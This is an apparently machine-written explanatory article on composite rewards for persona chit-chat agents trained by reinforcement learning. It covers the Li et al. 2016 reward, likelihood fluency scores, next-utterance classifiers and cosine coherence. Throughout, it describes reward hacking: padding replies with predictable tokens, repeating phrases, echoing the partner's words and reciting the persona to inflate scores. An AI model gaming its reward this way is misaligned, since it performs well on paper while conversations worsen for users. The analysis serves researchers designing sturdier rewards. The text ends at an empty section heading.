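# Composite learned rewards for chit-chat dialogue agents: scoring fluency, coherence and persona, and how the scores are gamed

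## Background: chit-chat agents, personas and training by reward

A chit-chat agent is a dialogue system that converses with a person on any subject, with no task to complete. Jiwei Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), gives its purpose as engaging users, comforting them, or just talking about whatever they like. Researchers usually build such an agent by training a neural network to imitate recorded conversations. Some then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the agent produces replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. No single program can score a good conversation, so these researchers add several partial scores into a composite reward. Typically, one score is for fluent language, one for replies that follow from what came before, and one for agreement with a persona, a few short sentences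 describing the character the agent must play. However, an agent can raise its composite reward without conversing any better.

### No task, no success rate

The designers of a system that finds restaurants can specify its goal. Evaluators can therefore measure how often it succeeds and prefer systems that need fewer turns, as Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) note in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*. Neither measure suits chit-chat, because there is no task to complete and a longer conversation is usually better than a short one. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, attribute the difficulty to the goals of conversation, which "can be highly subjective".

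Even if a good agent is defined as one that replies appropriately, Deriu and colleagues observe that nobody quite knows how to measure appropriateness. Human raters can judge it, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the agent tries, and human rewards are, according to Li's dissertation, costly and hard to scale up.

### PERSONA-CHAT

A persona partly solves this problem, because a program can check a reply against the persona's text. The standard collection of persona dialogues is PERSONA-CHAT, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write 1,155 personas of at least five sentences each. One example describes a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. Other workers rephrased the personas, so that "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan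 of Michael Jordan". The rephrased versions make the data harder for a model that only matches words.

The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona that the partner could not see, and told them to chat naturally and try to get to know each other. A string-matching check rejected messages that copied a persona sentence. The dataset has 10,907 dialogues and 162,064 utterances. In an early trial the workers talked too much about their own personas, so Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. An agent rewarded for mentioning its persona could develop the same problem.

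Zhang and colleagues also tried the task in reverse, predicting a speaker's persona from the dialogue. They said this moves chit-chat towards goal-directed dialogue, "which has metrics for success". Later persona rewards are based on much the same idea.

### What imitation leaves unsolved

Supervised training on such data adjusts a model to give high probability to the next utterance a human produced, but two faults remain.

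A dialogue model trained to maximise likelihood produces generic replies such as "I don't know". Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, explain that these replies are a safe guess because they are frequent in the training data and fit almost any context. The training objective also ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. When the researchers let two copies of an earlier model talk to each other, one exchange ended with both repeating "See you later" indefinitely.

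The model also contradicts itself, because it learned from thousands of different speakers and nothing in the training objective makes it answer consistently as one of them. In Li's dissertation, even a model with a learned representation of each speaker gave its major as business and then its college subject as psychology.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, giving a model a persona affected its replies but did little to stop it from contradicting itself. Workers chatted with several models, 100 dialogues for each, and rated consistency from 1 to 5, with "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" given as an example of inconsistency. Human partners averaged 4.36. A model that composed its own replies averaged 2.98 without a persona (standard deviation 1.45) and 3.14 with one (1.26), a difference too small to rely on. However, workers could pick the model's persona out of a pair 72% of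 the time when it had been given one, against 51% when it had not.

### The vocabulary of reward, on one exchange

In a sample dialogue from PERSONA-CHAT, one speaker's persona includes four children, a new cat and a love of *Game of Thrones*. The speaker says they are about to watch the show with their children, and the partner asks how old the children are. Suppose an agent must answer.

The **state** is the information available to the agent, namely its persona and the dialogue so far. The **action** is the whole reply, for instance "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21." The **policy** is the agent's probability distribution over all possible replies in that state. The **reward** is the reply's numerical score.

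Ideally, the reward would be the quality of the conversation as the partner experiences it, which theorists call the true reward. No program can compute that, so researchers use a **proxy reward**, a score that a program can compute instead. Here the proxy might be the similarity between the reply and the persona's sentences.

The usual training method is policy gradient, which samples replies from the model and adjusts its parameters to make replies with a reward above some baseline, such as the average, more probable and those below it less probable. Patlan, Tripathi and Korde (2021) give a similar explanation in *A Review of Dialogue Systems*.

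The agent could answer every question, whether about the weather or the partner's job, with "I have four children and I love *Game of Thrones*." These replies would get an excellent similarity score but ruin the conversation. This is **gaming**, which means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not improve the conversation or makes it worse. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, because policy gradient training makes high-scoring replies more probable, including those that just recite the persona.

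**Over-optimisation** is training past the point where a rising proxy score goes with rising quality. Early in training, an agent may raise its similarity score by mentioning its children when someone asks about family, which also improves the conversation. Later, the only way left to raise the score may be to mention them when nobody asked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which more proxy reward must mean strictly less true reward. It also summarises the best-known measurement of the effect, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, a large fixed reward model stood in for human judges, and its score rose at first and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point.

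In the wider literature, researchers mostly call gaming "reward hacking", but their definitions differ in what counts. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only if it ends with lower true reward than the policy it started from. By this definition, an agent that sometimes recites its persona but has improved overall is not hacking. A looser definition that includes such an agent is more useful for chit-chat, where developers want to catch the recitation before it outweighs the improvement.

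Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless as a guide. In every other case, some change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but whether training will find such a change has to be checked case by case.

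### The first composite: Li et al. (2016)

Li and colleagues built an early composite reward for chit-chat. It had three terms, none of them for persona, because PERSONA-CHAT did not yet exist. Their agent was a recurrent network that generated each reply from the previous two turns. It had been trained on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles with roughly 80 million pairs of context and reply.

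*Ease of answering* penalises a reply that invites a dull response. The researchers wrote a list of eight dull phrases, $s_1$ to $s_8$, among them "I have no idea", and used the supervised model to estimate how probable each phrase would be as an answer to the agent's reply $a$:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(s_k \mid a)}{N_k}$$

Here $p_{\text{seq2seq}}$ is the probability under the supervised model, and $N_k$ is the number of tokens (roughly, words) in phrase $s_k$. The term rises as the dull answers become less probable. The eight phrases don't cover every dull response, but Li and colleagues expected other dull responses to lie close to these in the model's internal representation, so that a model avoiding the eight would also avoid many others.

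*Information flow* penalises an agent for repeating itself. The network turns each utterance into a vector, and the term compares the vectors of two consecutive turns by the same agent, $h_{p_i}$ and $h_{p_{i+1}}$, through the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

Near-identical turns have a cosine close to 1 and earn almost nothing. The reward grows as the turns diverge.

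*Semantic coherence* is there because of the other two. Li and colleagues added it to avoid replies that are "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent", so they had foreseen gaming and built a term against it. It adds the log-probability of the reply given the previous two turns, $p_i$ and $q_i$, to the log-probability of recovering the partner's last turn $q_i$ from the reply, each divided by length:

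$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}} \log p^{\text{backward}}_{\text{seq2seq}}(q_i \mid a)$$

The backward part discourages generic replies. "I don't know" is a probable answer to nearly everything, so it gives little clue to what the partner said.

The full reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$. The researchers trained the agent first with supervised learning, then with policy gradient on the coherence term alone, and finally with policy gradient on the full reward in dialogues between two copies of the agent. These simulated dialogues began at two turns and grew to at most five, because the number of possible continuations grows very quickly with length. The researchers chose opening messages that were unlikely to draw the answer "I don't know what you are talking about".

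### What the reward bought

On 1,000 test messages, the reward-trained agent's simulated dialogues lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 2.68 for the supervised model and 3.40 for the mutual-information model. The mutual-information model generates candidate replies and reranks them by the backward probability, without the other two terms. The reward-trained agent also used a more varied vocabulary than either model.

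The length figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measured nearly the same things that training rewarded. The test ended a dialogue when an agent produced one of eight dull phrases or when two consecutive utterances by the same agent shared more than 80% of their words. Training had penalised replies that invite dull phrases and similarity between an agent's consecutive turns. Li and colleagues do not state whether the two lists of eight phrases are the same, but this hardly matters. An agent trained on the reward should do well on the test whether or not anyone would enjoy its conversation.

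Human judges are better evidence, since they did not apply these rules. They compared the agent with the mutual-information model. For simulated dialogues of five turns, they preferred the agent's in 72% of cases and the other model's in 12%, with the rest tied. They also found the agent's single replies easier to respond to, by 52% to 23%. They preferred its single replies overall by only 40% to 36%, which the researchers do not count as a significant gain. This pattern fits a reward that looks ahead, since the benefit appears over several turns and almost vanishes in a single reply. But the agent's dialogues were conversations between two copies of itself, and nobody in these tests talked to it.

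One of two failures Li and colleagues found was that some dialogues repeated in a cycle longer than one turn. In their example, one agent asks the other's name, hears "Daniel", asks its age and hears "Twelve. What's your name?" The first agent also answers "Daniel", then gives its age as twelve and asks for the name again. The researchers blame the short history that the model takes into account. The reward has the same limitation. Each answer fits its question, each question is easy to answer, and no agent's turn closely resembles its previous one, so there is no obvious reason for any of the reward's three terms to fall. The length test would not stop such a cycle either, so the researchers capped the test's dialogues at fewer than eight turns to limit the risk.

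The agent also sometimes started a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues see this as a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition, and the formulas support this view. The information flow term rewards a change of subject because it lowers the similarity between turns, and only the coherence term discourages it.

A third habit is harder to classify. The agent tended to end its replies with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The researchers report this with some approval because it hands the conversation back to the user, but it is also an easy way to make a dull answer less probable. The judges found the replies easier to respond to, so the habit was probably an improvement up to a point, but the reward has no term that marks where it stops helping.

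Li and colleagues concluded that a manually defined reward cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good. Li then trained a classifier to tell human dialogues from machine ones and used its output as the reward. In *You Impress Me*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) kept the weighted sum but used scores from pretrained and trained models, including one for the persona. Their agent, P² Bot, still fell into cycles and asked redundant questions. More recently, some persona training has used a large language model as the scorer. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prompt one to judge whether each utterance is consistent with the persona, and train on those judgments.

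## Scoring fluency with a language model's likelihood

Li and colleagues relied on one coherence term to discourage both ungrammatical and irrelevant replies. Liu and colleagues gave these two jobs to separate scores in P² Bot. Their fluency score, which they call language style, comes from GPT, a 2018 language model that predicts the next token of a text. For a reply $a$ with $|a|$ tokens, the score is

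$$R_1(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p_{\text{lm}}(a_t \mid a_{<t})$$

Here $p_{\text{lm}}(a_t \mid a_{<t})$ is GPT's probability for the token $a_t$, given the earlier tokens of the same reply. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible score is 0, which a reply gets only if GPT predicts every token with certainty. A score of −3 means the tokens had a typical probability of about 5%.

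Researchers often report this score as perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the score. A score of −3 is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because log-probability and perplexity are transformations of one underlying measure (*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, 2026), findings about perplexity also apply to the fluency score, except that a lower perplexity is a higher score.

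The formula leaves out the dialogue and the persona. "I have four children" gets the same score after a question about children as after one about the weather, even if the character has no children. The reply with the highest fluency score is therefore the same in every conversation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not depend on the context and rely on the coherence score to make up for it.

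### Choosing the scorer and the scale

GPT was trained on general text, which is rather different from chit-chat. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, trained a persona agent with a similar composite reward, but first tuned the scoring model on dialogue. They trained GPT for three passes over about 237,000 utterances from PERSONA-CHAT. The tuned model had a perplexity of 10.01 on about 26,000 other utterances from the dataset, compared with 108.29 for GPT without tuning. These perplexities correspond to fluency scores of −2.30 and −4.68.

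This is a good reason to tune, since untuned GPT gives a low score to the way people actually chat. The test shows that the tuned model gives ordinary chat a high probability, but it used only human utterances, so it doesn't show whether bad replies get a low one. Tuning also has a likely drawback, because the model learns which phrases crowdworkers use most often and will score them highly.

The raw score has no lower limit, so one garbled reply can outweigh everything else in a weighted sum. Mesgar and colleagues therefore use a bounded version:

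$$F(a) = \frac{\alpha - \text{NLL}(a)}{\alpha}$$

NLL, the mean negative log-likelihood, is the raw score with its sign changed. The researchers cap NLL at $\alpha$, which keeps $F$ between 0 and 1. They set $\alpha$ to 4, the highest NLL that the scorer gave to any of the supervised agent's replies on a development set.

Between its limits, $F$ is just the raw score divided by 4, plus 1, so bounding does not change the ranking of replies in that range, and the top score still goes to the most predictable reply. Bounding does limit the penalty for a very bad reply. A reply at −9 is six points worse than one at −3 on the raw scale, but only 0.25 worse on the bounded scale. However, all replies below −4 score zero, so an agent gets no credit for improving from −9 to −5. The bound also has to suit the scorer. With untuned GPT and $\alpha = 4$, an average human utterance from PERSONA-CHAT would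 score zero.

Mesgar and colleagues add a separate term for repetition, which P² Bot lacks:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of repeated tokens}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

By their definition, a repeated token is one that occurs more than once in a row.

### How an agent can game the score

Like likelihood training, the fluency score favours generic replies such as "I don't know". Mesgar and colleagues rely on the persona score to discourage these replies. When they trained an agent on the likelihood score alone, almost none of its replies expressed anything from the persona.

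Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why this pressure has no natural stopping point. They consider a generator that writes texts without a prompt while a fixed language model scores them. P² Bot's fluency score fits this description, because it disregards the prompt. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of the agent's replies, pooled over all its conversations. For replies of a fixed length $L$, the expected score is

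$$\mathbb{E}[R_1] = -\frac{1}{L}\left[ H(\pi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{lm}}) \right]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the replies are, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far their distribution is from the language model's. An agent can raise its score by writing more like the language model or by becoming less varied, and the score does not show which has happened. A KL penalty does not reward the loss of variety in this way. The agent gets the highest score by giving the single most probable reply every time, and would score worse if it reproduced the language model's distribution perfectly.

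**Padding** a reply with predictable tokens can raise its score because the total log-probability is divided by the reply's length. Without that division, the score would favour the shortest replies, since every extra token lowers the total. A reply of five tokens, each with a log-probability of −3, has an average of −3. If the agent adds five predictable tokens at −1 each, the total falls from −15 to −20, but the average rises to −2, which doubles the score on Mesgar and colleagues' scale from 0.25 to 0.5. Any token more predictable than the reply's current average raises the score, whether or not it adds any content. The only direct limit on padding is the maximum reply length, which is 20 tokens in Mesgar and colleagues' system and around 32 in P² Bot.

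The evidence is against Mesgar and colleagues' claim that their score has no length bias because they divide by length. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large, a successor to GPT, to compute the perplexity of 2,786 texts from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. The texts were all of high quality, so a good measure should have given them similar values. Instead, most texts under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and perplexity fell as length increased, becoming fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Nearly all chit-chat replies fall in the short, unstable range.

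In one example from Wang and colleagues, two sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined, probably because the first sentence makes the words of the second easier to predict. An agent could improve its score in the same way by adding a second sentence to every reply. They also found that removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, so two replies that a person would rate the same can receive quite different scores.

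**Repetition** is a cheap source of predictable tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that a language model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit by repeating the ends of their Wikipedia texts:

| Text added at the end | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
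|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 411.99 | – |
| Last token, once | 235.39 | 70.17% |
| Last token, 9 times | 36.48 | 0.54% |
| Last 5 tokens, once | 50.21 | 39.16% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 35.74 | 2.40% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.84 | 0% |

The last column is a better guide than the means, which a few extreme texts dominate. Doubling one word usually worsens the score, as it should, but repeating a ten-token phrase even once almost always improves it.

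Mesgar and colleagues' repetition term covers only part of this table. It penalises long runs of one word but can miss a repeated phrase, because no word in the phrase has to follow itself. When they trained an agent on the persona score alone, it produced both kinds of output. One reply was "hunting" repeated six times, which the term would catch, and another was "i also fix airplanes. i also fix airplanes.", which it would miss.

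A broader penalty could count repeated phrases, but the agent might then use the same few phrases across different replies. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that ordinary likelihood training gives too much probability to repeats and frequent words, so they trained models to avoid repetition. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) tested a GPT-2 model trained this way, always choosing the most probable next token. A measure of repeated four-token sequences within a text fell from 0.584 to 0.004, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar a model's outputs are to one another, rose from 0.65 to 0.78.

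### Is the most likely text the text people prefer?

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages, generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods, and compared them with human writing. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step, produced text with a perplexity of 1.48, compared with 12.38 for the human text. Always choosing the most probable next token gave 1.50, and 74% of those passages got stuck in a loop, compared with 0.28% of the human ones.

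At the other extreme, sampling directly from the model's probabilities gave a perplexity of 22.73 and often produced incoherent text. Human writing fell between the two extremes. An agent that starts with incoherent samples would at first improve by raising their likelihood, but the fluency score would keep rewarding higher likelihood past the human level.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a larger language model would not fix the problem. They also collected 20 human ratings of how typical each text seemed, for 200 texts per method. They combined these ratings with the model's probabilities in a measure called HUSE, which is high when a classifier cannot tell machine text from human text. A method whose output had a perplexity of 13.13, close to that of human text, scored 0.97, while one with a perplexity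 of 3.48 scored 0.08. But because the classifier uses both the ratings and the probabilities, unusually probable text may score badly even if people like it.

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence. The researchers had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 machine-written continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with total log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. The researchers call this the likelihood trap.

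Their examples illustrate both sides of the peak. After an opening about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 is a string of names and fragments, one at −86 is a reasonable sentence, and one at −23 mostly repeats the opening.

The continuations were 30 tokens long, so the peak is at about −1.9 per token. That would be about 0.52 on Mesgar and colleagues' bounded scale, which leaves almost half the scale above it. The peak's exact position would differ for another scorer and for chit-chat, and 100 sentences are too few to estimate it precisely, so the shape of the curve matters more. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues also found that fewer than 0.5% of the model's own samples were beyond the peak. Sampling alone will rarely produce replies in that region, but reinforcement learning on the fluency score makes them more probable.

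### Likelihood and current models

These experiments used GPT-2, which is now very old, but more recent researchers have the same reservations. Franca and Tong studied diffusion language models, which write a text by refining many positions at once instead of going from left to right. Researchers commonly evaluate these models by the perplexity of their output under GPT-2 Large. To test this practice, Franca and Tong built four text generators that involved no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens, beginning with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to". Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, nearly as good as the 17.1 of real web text and much better than the 35.3 of an ordinary trained language model.

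Part of this success must come from repetition, since the test texts were 1,024 tokens long and the cycle began again twice. A chit-chat reply is too short to repeat a cycle that long, but the result still shows that a text can get a good likelihood without containing a single sentence.

The problem persists with newer scoring models. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B did not agree with coherence, and that highly repetitive text could have low perplexity. *Look It Up* (2026), on watermarking language model output, reports perplexity under Gemma 4 31B only because this is customary, and describes its other quality measures as more reliable. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) notes that human text generally has higher perplexity than the scoring model's own output.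 *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets low perplexity as conventionality and associates higher values with human creativity.

These remarks come from work on other subjects and are less informative than a new version of the crowdworker experiment would be, but they suggest that the fluency score has become less useful as agents have improved. In 2020, an agent's replies might well have been less fluent than a person's. A current model's replies may already be more predictable than a person's, and if so, rewarding likelihood would move them further from human conversation.

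One alternative is to ask a large language model which of two texts is better. In Franca and Tong's study, three of four such judges ranked all the untrained generators below every trained model. Such judges also measure something other than likelihood. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a slight correlation, around −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. But a judge that grades one reply at a time can still give top marks to the same reply in every conversation, so Franca and Tong recommend measuring diversity as well.

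### What the score still catches

A composite reward still needs a component that responds to bad grammar. P² Bot's other scorers learned from human sentences, the coherence scorer by distinguishing the real next utterance from another human utterance, and the persona scorer by distinguishing the speaker's real persona from someone else's. Neither task included broken sentences, so neither provided much training signal for penalizing them. An agent might therefore score well on both with ungrammatical utterances that keep the important words.

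The likelihood score is sensitive to this kind of failure. In the phone menu example, the nonsense averaged −7.6 per token and the reasonable sentence −2.9. This protection is more valuable because P² Bot samples its training replies token by token from the agent's full distribution, and Holtzman and colleagues found that such sampling lets in improbable tokens that ruin a text. The fluency score makes these replies less probable before a high persona score can reinforce them.

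The evidence therefore supports using the score to remove very unlikely replies, but gives little reason to reward likelihood beyond the human level. A designer could stop the reward from rising once likelihood passes a cutoff, but the cutoff is hard to choose. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tried something similar when generating text. They discarded every continuation more probable than their peak and favoured the likelier of the rest. This did worse than all the other methods they tested. One reason they suggest is that a single cutoff removed almost nothing for some openings and nearly half the samples for others. Even a perfectly placed cutoff would not exclude all low-quality text, since *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes a way to generate such text with the same perplexity as human writing.

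## Scoring coherence with a next-utterance classifier

Liu and colleagues use a next-utterance classifier to detect fluent replies unrelated to the conversation. The classifier estimates the probability that a reply is the real next turn.

### How the classifier works

The classifier is a small addition to P² Bot's agent, a version of GPT with 12 layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token from that token and the ones before it. The input consists of the persona, the dialogue so far and a reply, and Liu and colleagues add a special token at the end. Because this token comes last, its vector in the final layer can depend on the whole input. The classifier turns that vector into a score.

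Training also requires wrong replies, which PERSONA-CHAT does not contain. For each real reply, the researchers pick another utterance, called a distractor, at random and train the classifier to score the real reply higher. After the question about the children's ages, the real reply might be "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21" and the distractor "I love to ski." The agent learns this task during supervised training, while it also learns to generate replies.

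When the trained agent talks, the classifier helps it choose among candidate replies, with a weight of 0.9 against 0.1 for the reply's own length-normalised log-probability. In reinforcement learning, the classifier supplies the coherence reward:

$$R_2(a) = \log p_\theta(y = 1 \mid a, s)$$

Here $s$ is the state (the persona and the dialogue so far), $y = 1$ means that reply $a$ is the next utterance, and $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters.

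### What the logarithm rewards

Raising a reply's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.30 to its coherence score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10. Like the raw fluency score, the coherence score has no lower limit, so a reply with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.21. If the classifier computes its probability $p$ from a raw score with the usual logistic function, the coherence score rises with that raw score at a rate of $1 - p$. A small increase in the raw score then adds 99 times as much to the coherence score at $p = 0.01$ as at $p = 0.99$.

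The coherence score therefore penalises obviously irrelevant replies but barely separates passable replies from good ones. This helps when the classifier is unreliable, because an agent whose replies already have a coherence probability of 0.9 has little to gain by exploiting it further.

It is also worth asking which replies would get a high probability from a perfect classifier. If its training data contained equal numbers of real and random replies, its output would be

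$$p(y = 1 \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s) + P(a)}$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is how often people give reply $a$ in state $s$, and $P(a)$ is how often the reply occurs in the whole dataset. "I don't know" is about as common in one conversation as in another, so it would get roughly 0.5, a reward of −0.69. A reply ten times as common here as elsewhere would get 0.91, a reward of −0.10. The score should therefore discourage generic replies, much as the backward term did in Li and colleagues' 2016 reward. However, it measures how distinctive a reply is of this conversation, and a distinctive reply can still be a bad one. The real probabilities may also be shifted up or down if the training loss only compares the two replies' scores.

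### Word overlap as a shortcut

A real classifier approximates this ideal using the cues that are easiest to learn. A random distractor is usually about a different topic, so the classifier may reject it just by checking whether it shares words with the dialogue. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) notes that models trained on random distractors learn to equate coherence with similar content. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, describe the same weakness in models that choose a reply from a list.

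*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset of conversations about daily life, in which annotators wrote five relevant replies to each of 19,071 contexts. For 11,429 of these contexts, annotators also wrote five adversarial replies, which borrow words from the conversation but don't answer it. In one dialogue, a speaker claims to do 30 push-ups a minute, and an adversarial reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

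Like P² Bot's classifier, the researchers' scorer, DEB, scores a reply from the vector of a special token, but it uses BERT, a language model that represents each token using the text on both sides of it. They trained DEB on about 650 million Reddit exchanges, with random distractors, and then tuned it on their own dataset. They compared it with several other scorers, including RUBER-Large, which uses an older recurrent network. Each test had equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant replies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

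| Scorer | Irrelevant replies used in tuning | Accuracy, random replies | Accuracy, adversarial replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| DEB | Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35% | 68.94% |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 63.99% | 90.49% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.91% | 86.54% |

The 66.75% figure includes the relevant replies, most of which DEB classified correctly. It recognised only 45.6% of the adversarial replies as irrelevant. Sai and colleagues did not test P² Bot's classifier, but it had the same kind of training on far fewer dialogues. An agent trained on that classifier's score could probably earn reward by reusing the partner's words without answering the partner.

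Adding even a few adversarial examples to the training data helps. With examples for just 100 contexts, DEB recognised 70.85% of the adversarial replies. Part of this gain may come from quirks in how the annotators wrote. Their adversarial replies averaged 13.8 words and their relevant ones 10.1, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by length. RUBER-Large did much worse on random replies after tuning on adversarial ones alone, which also suggests that it had learned features specific to this test. An agent in training may find faults that no annotator thought of.

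Human annotators are expensive, so Lee and colleagues had a large language model write the adversarial replies, and they report better results than with other automatic methods. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models to evaluate dialogue, similarly uses GPT-4 to write adversarial replies for PERSONA-CHAT because the dataset has none. Generating replies this way makes such tests much cheaper to build, but GPT-4's bad replies may not expose errors that a similar LLM judge would make.

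DEB also accepted most broken sentences, so these have to be penalized through the fluency score. It accepted 87.9% of relevant replies as written, 69.3% after Sai and colleagues jumbled the words, and 60.1% after they removed everything but the nouns.

Such classifiers can still be useful despite these failures. On replies from five dialogue systems, DEB's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of fluency and coherence together, compared with 0.26 for RUBER-Large. But nobody had trained those systems to raise DEB's score, and the correlation could well fall once training favors replies that DEB overrates.

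### Cosine similarity

In Mesgar and colleagues' reward, similarity is the definition of coherence. They use BERT to compute a vector for each token, average the vectors in the reply $r$ and in the partner's last utterance $u$, and take the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

$$R_2 = \cos(\vec{r}, \vec{u})$$

The agent, TransferTransfo, already had a next-utterance classifier from supervised training, but the reward uses cosine similarity instead. Cosine similarity needs no training on distractors, and it stays between −1 and 1, so one bad reply cannot dominate the reward.

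Under this formula, however, the best possible reply is a copy of what the partner just said. If the partner asks "What do you do for a living?", repeating the question scores 1, while "I fix airplanes" must score less. The agent's generation procedure filters out direct copies of earlier utterances, so an agent gaming this score would more likely paraphrase its partner. The formula also leaves out everything before the last utterance, so a reply may lose points for returning to an earlier topic but loses none for contradicting an earlier answer.

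Mesgar and colleagues trained one agent on the cosine alone and another on the full reward. The cosine-only agent's replies had a lower word-overlap F1 with the human replies, 16.12 compared with 20.75. (F1 combines the share of the agent's words that appear in the human reply with the share of the human's words that appear in the agent's.) Its repetition rate was higher, 13.36% compared with 9.61%. Neither measure compares a reply with the partner's last turn, so we can't tell from these scores whether the cosine-only agent echoed its partner.

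F1 rose from 17.06 for the supervised agent to 17.78 for the agent trained with the full reward. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the latter isn't merely repeating its persona or earlier utterances, but the evidence is weak because a small average gain is compatible with more echoing in some replies. Human judges rated the two agents' replies 3.33 and 3.50 out of 5, but a single rating covered coherence, grammar and repetition together.

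### The persona as another shortcut

P² Bot's classifier receives the persona as well as the dialogue. The workers who wrote PERSONA-CHAT talked about their personas, so a reply that matches the persona is more likely to be the real one. A classifier can learn to favor such replies whether or not they fit the question.

Liu and colleagues gave the model 20 candidate replies and counted how often it ranked the real one first, where guessing would give 5%. A variant with no persona scored 65.5%. The score was 68.7% with rephrased personas, and the full P² Bot reached 81.9% with the personas in their original wording. Reinforcement learning barely changed the ranking on rephrased personas, so most of the increase probably comes from words that the reply shares with the persona.

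If so, an agent that recites its persona could raise its coherence score along with its persona score, although the coherence score is meant to restrain recitation. Even a perfect classifier would have this problem. Suppose that people with four children mention them in one of every 1,000 replies to a question about the weather, and that four children are mentioned in one of every 10,000 replies across the whole dataset. By the formula above, such a reply to the weather question gets a probability of 0.91 and loses only 0.10 points. It scores well because mentions of four children are ten times rarer in the dataset as a whole, even if nobody thinks it a good answer.

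One remedy would be to leave the persona out of the classifier's input. This would lower ranking accuracy only slightly on rephrased personas, and some of the accuracy lost on the original personas would have come from the shortcut.

Some evidence suggests that a coherence score can keep an agent from merely reciting its persona. In *COSPLAY*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent when ideas from both speakers' personas came up later in a simulated dialogue. The agent stopped responding to its partner and rambled about itself. By their account, adding a coherence score led it to ask questions instead, which kept the dialogue coherent and drew out the partner's persona.

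But recitation is harder to detect when it makes up only part of a reply. Xu and colleagues give the example of an earlier model that answered a question about its family with "They are okey, but I like to sing in the park". The first half answers the question and the second recites the persona. A classifier trained only to reject random distractors gets few training examples like this.

### When the agent and the scorer share parameters

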